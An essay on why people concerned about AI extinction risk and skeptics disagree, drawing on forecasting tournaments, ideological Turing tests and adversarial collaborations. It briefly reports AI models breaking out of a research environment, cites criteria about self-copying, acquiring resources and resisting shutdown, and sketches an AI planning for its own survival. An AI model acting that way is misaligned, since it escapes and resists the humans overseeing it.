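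Among the questions that resolve by 2030, the most informative for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds. If at least three of five well-known alignment researchers halved their estimates of the risk, the median concerned participant's estimate would fall from 25 to 6 percent, but the median skeptic's wouldn't change. For the skeptics, the most informative question was whether the tournament's superforecasters would come to put the risk at 5 percent or more, which would raise the median skeptic's estimate from 0.1 to 1 percent.

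This resembles what Sherman and colleagues saw in the affirmative action debate, where each side treated only its own experience as a source of insight. Rosenberg and colleagues offer a more charitable reading, that people assume there must be good new evidence when someone whose reasoning they trust changes position. That is a sensible way to learn from others, but it doesn't help two groups that already distrust each other's reasoning.

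### Different futures and different starting points

The groups were much closer on some questions about the distant future. The median concerned participant saw an 88 percent chance that AI would outperform people at more than 95 percent of economically relevant mental work by 2100, and the median skeptic saw a 90 percent chance. But they disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The median concerned participant expected this by 2045, while the median skeptic said 2450, and three skeptics said never. Skeptics expected that a long tail of tasks would still need people, that robotics would progress slowly, and that people would decide not to deploy some powerful systems.

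At one participant's suggestion, the researchers also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes from AI, including extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and very low well-being. These are the median forecasts for when one of them would occur:

| Period | Concerned | Skeptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not in the next thousand years | 60% | 70% |

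The concerned put the chance of disaster over a thousand years at about 40 percent, and the skeptics put it at about 30 percent. Many skeptics considered their own forecasts worryingly high, which is evidence against the view that skeptics are complacent about AI. One said that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

The agreement depends on grouping very different outcomes together. The concerned group's median probability that AI would intentionally cause extinction by 2100 was 12 percent, while the skeptics' was 0.02 percent. Definitions also matter in a newer survey, described in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Noetel, 2026), in which 272 experts rated 24 risks from AI in late 2025. According to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, they gave 18 of these risks more than a 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if nobody takes extra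 precautions. But the survey counted $100 billion in damage as catastrophic, so we can learn little about extinction from the results.

Rosenberg and colleagues suspect that the remaining disagreement is about more than AI. The skeptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly and that long chains of events rarely work out as theories predict. The concerned started from the extinction of large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. Both groups agreed that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about whether the extraordinary claim was that AI will kill everyone or that people will go on living safely alongside something smarter than they are.

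This is the least tested of the four explanations. It comes from the researchers' reading of what participants wrote, and they don't know whether professional training, personality, social incentives or something else explains the difference. But it fits what Koçak and colleagues found among podcast guests, who disagreed mostly about causes and forecasts.

### Whose forecasts have held up?

If one side had a much better record, the other would have a reason to defer to it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025) gives scores for the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions whose answers were known by then. Everyone had underestimated AI, superforecasters most of all. These are the average probabilities that each group had given to what actually happened:

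| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading comprehension) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The concerned can fairly say that the superforecasters' tendency to expect slow change made them less accurate here. But the same tendency made them more accurate on climate technology. Green hydrogen cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Both groups also overestimated the growth of machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air, experts by more than superforecasters. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters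 in both groups did no better than a simple rule that extended existing trends.

Accuracy on these questions also had almost no correlation with views on long-run risk. Neither side can yet use its record to settle the argument about 2100, and accuracy over three years may be weak evidence of accuracy over eighty anyway.

Most of the follow-up's cruxes won't resolve until 2030, but one appears to have resolved early. That crux was whether AI would be responsible for solving one of a short list of famous mathematical problems, including the unsolved Millennium Prize problems. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, as Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The hypothesis is one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, as Yates (2026) explains in *AI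 may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*. A panel of experts makes the final decision on whether the result counts.

The skeptics had thought this more likely than the concerned did, with medians of 20 and 10 percent. Neither group had expected it to affect the risk much. The median skeptic forecast a risk of 0.12 percent if it happened and 0.10 percent if it didn't. The median concerned participant forecast a slightly lower risk if it happened, 20 percent compared with about 24.

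The METR question would matter more. Skeptics had said that real-world demonstrations would persuade them more than theory, and OpenAI's models provided that kind of demonstration when they broke out of their research environment in July 2026. But a single breakout does not meet the question's terms, which also require evidence that models can copy themselves, acquire resources and withstand attempts to shut them down.

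## Do steelmanning and ideological Turing tests help?

The forecasters who argued about AI for eight weeks could summarize each other's cases fairly well, but their views didn't converge, and only the researchers judged the summaries. People who write about how to disagree often recommend two other exercises. Steelmanning means answering the strongest version of an opposing argument one can construct. An ideological Turing test checks whether someone can state an opposing view well enough for its supporters to mistake them for a fellow supporter.

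A steelman is the strongest version of an opponent's argument, the opposite of a straw man, which is a weak version that is easy to refute. *The Ideological Turing Test* (Brand, Brady and Stafford, 2025) quotes a related rule that the philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed in 2013. Before criticizing a position, critics should restate it so clearly and fairly that its holder says, "Thanks, I wish I'd thought of putting it that way." This is stricter than steelmanning because the opponent has to recognize the improved version as their own view.

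In June 2011, the economist Bryan Caplan proposed the ideological Turing test, named after Alan Turing's test of whether a computer can pass for a human. LessWrong's *Ideological Turing Tests* recounts his offer to join a chat room with five liberal social scientists, where liberal readers would ask questions for an hour and then vote on who wasn't really a liberal. The liberal economist Paul Krugman would do the same among libertarians.

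The two exercises can produce quite different results. The skeptics in the forecasting study argued that killing everyone is hard, and someone who is concerned about AI could restate that argument in at least three ways:

| Version | Argument |
|---|---|
| Straw man | AI is only software, so it can't hurt anybody, and we can always pull the plug. |
| Steelman | An AI that wanted to survive would need people to run its power plants and chip factories. Killing us would be suicide until robots could do all that work. |
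| One a skeptic might sign | Billions of people live all over the world, some of them in very remote places, and they would fight back. AI could contribute to a terrible disaster, but nobody has shown in any detail how it would kill every last person, so I think extinction this century is very unlikely. |

The steelman is a decent argument, but it assumes that an AI would plan for its own survival, which many skeptics doubt. It also implies that the danger will arrive with capable robots. A skeptic who adopted it would end up defending the other side's premises. The last version fits the skeptics' own forecasts, in which lesser disasters from AI were far more likely than extinction, but only a skeptic can say whether they would endorse it.

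### Which skill matters more?

Rationalist writers, many of whom are concerned about AI, disagree about which exercise people should practice. Rob Bensinger, who has worked at Yudkowsky's institute, argues in *ITT-passing and civility are good; "charity" is bad; steelmanning is niche* (2022) that people in an argument should mostly focus on learning about the subject, finding cruxes and trying to pass each other's ideological Turing tests. He thinks that steelmanning, which replaces someone's belief with a better one, makes it harder to notice their mistakes and understand what they really think. He quotes Holden Karnofsky's complaint that steelmanned versions of his arguments "rarely resemble my actual views". Bensinger doesn't care whether people can copy an opponent's jargon, as long as they can describe the opponent's beliefs and reasoning correctly.

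In *On the Contrary, Steelmanning Is Normal; ITT-Passing Is Niche*, Davis (2024) replies that he usually wants to know about the world, not about other people's ideas of it. He admits that he couldn't pass as a believer in extrasensory perception and thinks this is basically fine. He also doesn't want critics to have to pass an ideological Turing test of his views first, because that would make it harder for them to tell him about his errors. But improving an argument seems to him a normal part of inquiry. When a colleague suggests a change to his code, he often accepts it with edits of his own, and he sees no reason to treat a flawed criticism differently.

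If the aim is to find out whether AI is dangerous, Davis has the better case. A badly put objection can still be sound, and someone who refutes only the bad version doesn't learn whether the objection is right. This may matter especially for AI risk. A commenter on Bensinger's post pointed out that people who find the first arguments for concern convincing are more likely to keep reading, so those who know the arguments best may lean toward concern. Skeptics who stopped reading early may have had good objections that they never developed, and steelmanning could recover them.

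However, naive realism is partly a belief about other people, and Bensinger's advice is more useful for correcting that belief. Someone can build an excellent steelman and still think that the skeptics are ignorant or corrupt. They may even feel superior for having supplied an argument that the skeptics couldn't. An ideological Turing test judged by skeptics could show them that they were wrong about what skeptics think.

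Davis allows for this. He would ask someone to restate his view if he suspected they cared more about winning than about the truth, or if they kept attacking a straw man. He also accepts that some people make an argument worse when they think they are steelmanning it, and that they should try the ideological Turing test first. He considers all these cases signs that a conversation has gone wrong, but people in the AI dispute suspect each other's motives so often that his exceptions would apply to much of that dispute.

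Bensinger also objects to the popular advice to be "charitable", because it confuses being friendly to people with having accurate beliefs about them. Understanding opponents, thinking better of them, and agreeing with them are separate aims, and the experiments suggest that people can achieve one without the others.

### Can people state the other side's case?

Brand and colleagues asked 600 people in the UK, 100 on each side of each of the debates about veganism, Covid-19 vaccines and Brexit, to give three reasons that someone on their own side might offer and three that an opponent might offer. Another 1,200 people, who didn't know which side the writers were on, rated their agreement with these reasons on a seven-point scale.

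An imitation passed the absolute test if a rater who really held the view agreed or strongly agreed with it. It passed the relative test if its rating was at least as high as the average that the side gave its own members' reasons. These are the pass rates:

| Writers | Absolute | Relative |
|---|---|---|
| Vegans, arguing against veganism | 32% | 71% |
| Non-vegans, arguing for it | 71% | 71% |
| Vaccine opponents, arguing for vaccines | 54% | 54% |
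| Vaccine supporters, arguing against them | 49% | 54% |
| Leavers, arguing against Brexit | 46% | 64% |
| Remainers, arguing for it | 44% | 66% |

People on both sides of each debate did about equally well on the relative test, which allows for how much a side likes its own arguments. But this test can be too easy to pass. Non-vegans gave their own side's reasons against veganism an average rating of only 4.49. Brand and colleagues rounded this to 4, so a vegan's imitation could pass even if a non-vegan neither agreed nor disagreed with it.

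They also removed insults before showing the reasons to raters. One writer had attributed an anti-vaccine reason to "one of those idiots who thinks they will become magnetic", but the raters saw it as a plain first-person statement. An imitation could therefore pass even if its writer had shown contempt for the people being imitated.

*Both Democrats and Republicans can pass the Ideological Turing Test*, published in Experimental History, reports a test closer to Caplan's idea. The psychologist Adam Mastroianni ran it with Jason Dana and Kris Nichols in 2019, on American party politics. They asked 902 Democrats and Republicans to write at least 100 words on why they belonged to a party. A random half pretended to belong to the other party, while the rest wrote about their own. Writers earned a bonus if most readers believed them. Then 746 other partisans each read 16 statements and guessed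 which were real.

The readers did no better than chance, even with statements supposedly from their own party. Strong partisans imitated the other side as well as moderates did, and having friends in the other party made little difference. A statistical model classified about 70 percent of the statements correctly, so the fakes differed from the real statements in ways that readers missed. Individual writers' predictions of how many readers they would fool did not correlate with the results.

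This is decent evidence that Democrats and Republicans know the outline of each other's case. It is weaker evidence of deep understanding, because the writers produced only 100 words and didn't face the questioning Caplan had proposed. Performance may also depend on the issue. Mastroianni mentions a study by Mike Yeomans in which people were bad at pretending to support or oppose Obamacare.

### Does it make them think better of opponents?

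People can understand the other party's case clearly and still dislike its members. Mastroianni notes that 83 percent of Democrats have an unfavorable view of Republicans, and that Republicans feel much the same about Democrats.

Brand and colleagues found that people who passed an ideological Turing test tended to judge their opponents less harshly. For the veganism and Brexit debates, they asked participants beforehand whether their opponents were ignorant, irrational or immoral and whether they had good reasons. People who passed were less likely to endorse the negative descriptions and more likely to credit opponents with good reasons, but most of the differences were small. On Brexit, 41 percent of those who passed the absolute test rejected the idea that their opponents were ignorant, compared with 38 percent of those who failed.

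The gap was much bigger for veganism, where 70 percent of those who passed the absolute test rejected the idea that their opponents were immoral, compared with 44 percent of those who failed. On the relative test, the figures were 58 and 56 percent. Most of the larger gap may reflect which side people were on, because the absolute test was much easier for non-vegans, who may also be less inclined than vegans to call the other side immoral.

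These are correlations. People who already respect their opponents may try harder to represent them well, or people who understand their opponents may come to respect them. People who said they read more about the subject or talked more with opponents were no more likely to pass, and on the absolute test for veganism they were less likely to.

An experiment can give better evidence of cause and effect. In *The Ideological Turing Test for Moderation of Outgroup Affective Animosity*, Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2025) randomly assigned 203 students to defend either their own side or the opposite side of divisive issues such as abortion law. Of these students, 151 prepared arguments and then debated another student in an anonymous chat, and 52 in later sessions only wrote arguments. Part of each student's reward depended on convincing judges both that their argument was better and that they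 believed it.

The students rated how warmly they felt toward someone who disagreed with them on the issue, and how far they agreed with the policy. They answered before the exercise, right after it, and again two to six weeks later. These are the average changes among those who argued the opposite side, in standard deviations:

| | Right after | Two to six weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth, after writing | +0.45 | −0.15 |
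| Warmth, after debating | +0.26 | +0.37 |
| Movement toward the other position, after writing | +0.91 | +0.73 |
| Movement toward the other position, after debating | +0.61 | +0.50 |

The writers' extra warmth had disappeared by the follow-up, when their change of −0.15 was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The debaters' warmth lasted, but it may have come from talking to an opponent rather than from arguing the other side. Right after the exercise, debaters who switched sides had gained only 0.11 more than debaters who defended their own view. The difference was 0.21 at the follow-up, and neither difference was statistically significant. The comparison between writing and debating is also weak, because the researchers ran the two in sequence instead of assigning students to them at random, and only about 26 writers argued each side.

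Students who convinced the judges also didn't warm to their opponents more than the others did, so any benefit of the exercise seems to come from attempting it rather than from passing.

### Does it change their minds?

Gamba and colleagues found larger and more lasting changes in what students thought about the policies than in how they felt about opponents. Writers who argued the opposite side moved 0.78 standard deviations further than writers who argued their own, both right after the exercise and weeks later. Among debaters, the difference was 0.42 right after the exercise and was no longer detectable at the follow-up.

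This isn't obviously a good thing, because the students moved toward whichever position they had been randomly assigned to defend. If the concerned and the skeptical each spent an hour defending the other's view of AI, their forecasts might move closer together, but neither group would have learned anything about AI unless they had come across arguments they hadn't considered.

Imagining an opponent's perspective can also make people harder to persuade. Catapano, Tormala and Rucker found in *Perspective Taking and Self-Persuasion* (2019) that people who came up with arguments against their own view became less open to changing it if they did so from the perspective of someone who held the opposing view. They tended to produce arguments that appealed to that person's values, and those arguments didn't persuade them. The effect was weaker when the imagined opponent shared their overall values.

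The finding suggests a trade-off between the two exercises. An argument that skeptics would recognize as their own may not persuade someone concerned about AI risk, who is more likely to be moved by a steelman built on premises they already hold. The problem could be milder in the AI dispute than in party politics, since podcast guests disagreed more about causes and forecasts than about values, but nobody has tested this.

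In adversarial collaborations, scientists go further than either exercise by designing studies with their opponents. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (Isch, Tetlock and Clark, 2025) reports on surveys of and interviews with 29 scholars from 13 such projects, most of them in psychology and economics. About 34 percent said that they or their opponents had changed their beliefs, 24 percent said that nobody had, and about 41 percent gave answers that the researchers coded as complicated. One scholar said that people don't change their minds much but do become a little more open-minded.

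Many felt they had gained something else. Some had learned when their own theory held and when their opponent's did. One team found that one of its own analytical choices had partly caused a drastic conflict with the existing model. Most thought the work was better than their usual research, and serious conflict was rare. Of the 29, 27 would do it again, though nine of those only under particular conditions.

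Some of the scholars seem to have remained naive realists after the experience. None said that the results favored their opponent's view over their own, while five said that their opponent hadn't changed their view enough given the evidence. Some of them may have been right, and scholars whose theories did well may have been more willing to answer. But it would be surprising if the results had favored nobody's opponent. Isch and colleagues contacted 87 people and heard back only from those who had finished or nearly finished a project, so the scholars who had the worst experiences are probably missing.

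### Attempts on AI risk

Liron Shapira, who hosts the podcast *Doom Debates* and puts the chance of doom at around 50 percent, prepared to debate the economist Robin Hanson by reading nearly everything Hanson had written on the subject and practicing an elaborate ideological Turing test of Hanson's views. According to Shapira's *Robin Hanson AI X-Risk Debate*, this "wasn't quite enough" to anticipate all of Hanson's answers. Shapira also found that he understood Hanson better while spending five hours reviewing the recording than during the two-hour conversation.

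Shapira reports in *Robin Hanson and Liron Shapira Debate AI X-Risk* that after the debate he still put the risk near 50 percent and Hanson still put it below 1 percent. But Shapira says that he looks for cruxes and doesn't try to convert his guests, and by that standard the debate achieved something, because it gave each of them a specific claim to argue about. Hanson extrapolates from how fast machines replace human workers and thinks human-level AI could take a century. Shapira looks at how many kinds of task AI can do and how well, and sees much faster progress.

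In a 2026 episode, Shapira debated Steven Balik, a critic of Yudkowsky, about whether Yudkowsky had called for violence. One chapter is titled "Liron Passes the Ideological Turing Test", and in the next the two men find common ground. Balik was there to object if Shapira misrepresented him, so the exercise resembles Dennett's rule. But the chapter titles come from Doom Debates, Shapira's own show, and people can be bad judges of their own imitations, as Mastroianni's writers were.

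Rationalists organized an ideological Turing test on vegetarianism in 2015, but nobody seems to have published one on AI risk in which judges didn't know who was pretending. Such a test could show whether people worried about AI risk and skeptics can each pass as the other. The judges would need to ask questions, because a short statement that killing everyone is hard would be easy to fake, and Shapira discovered the gaps in his imitation of Hanson only when the real Hanson answered him.
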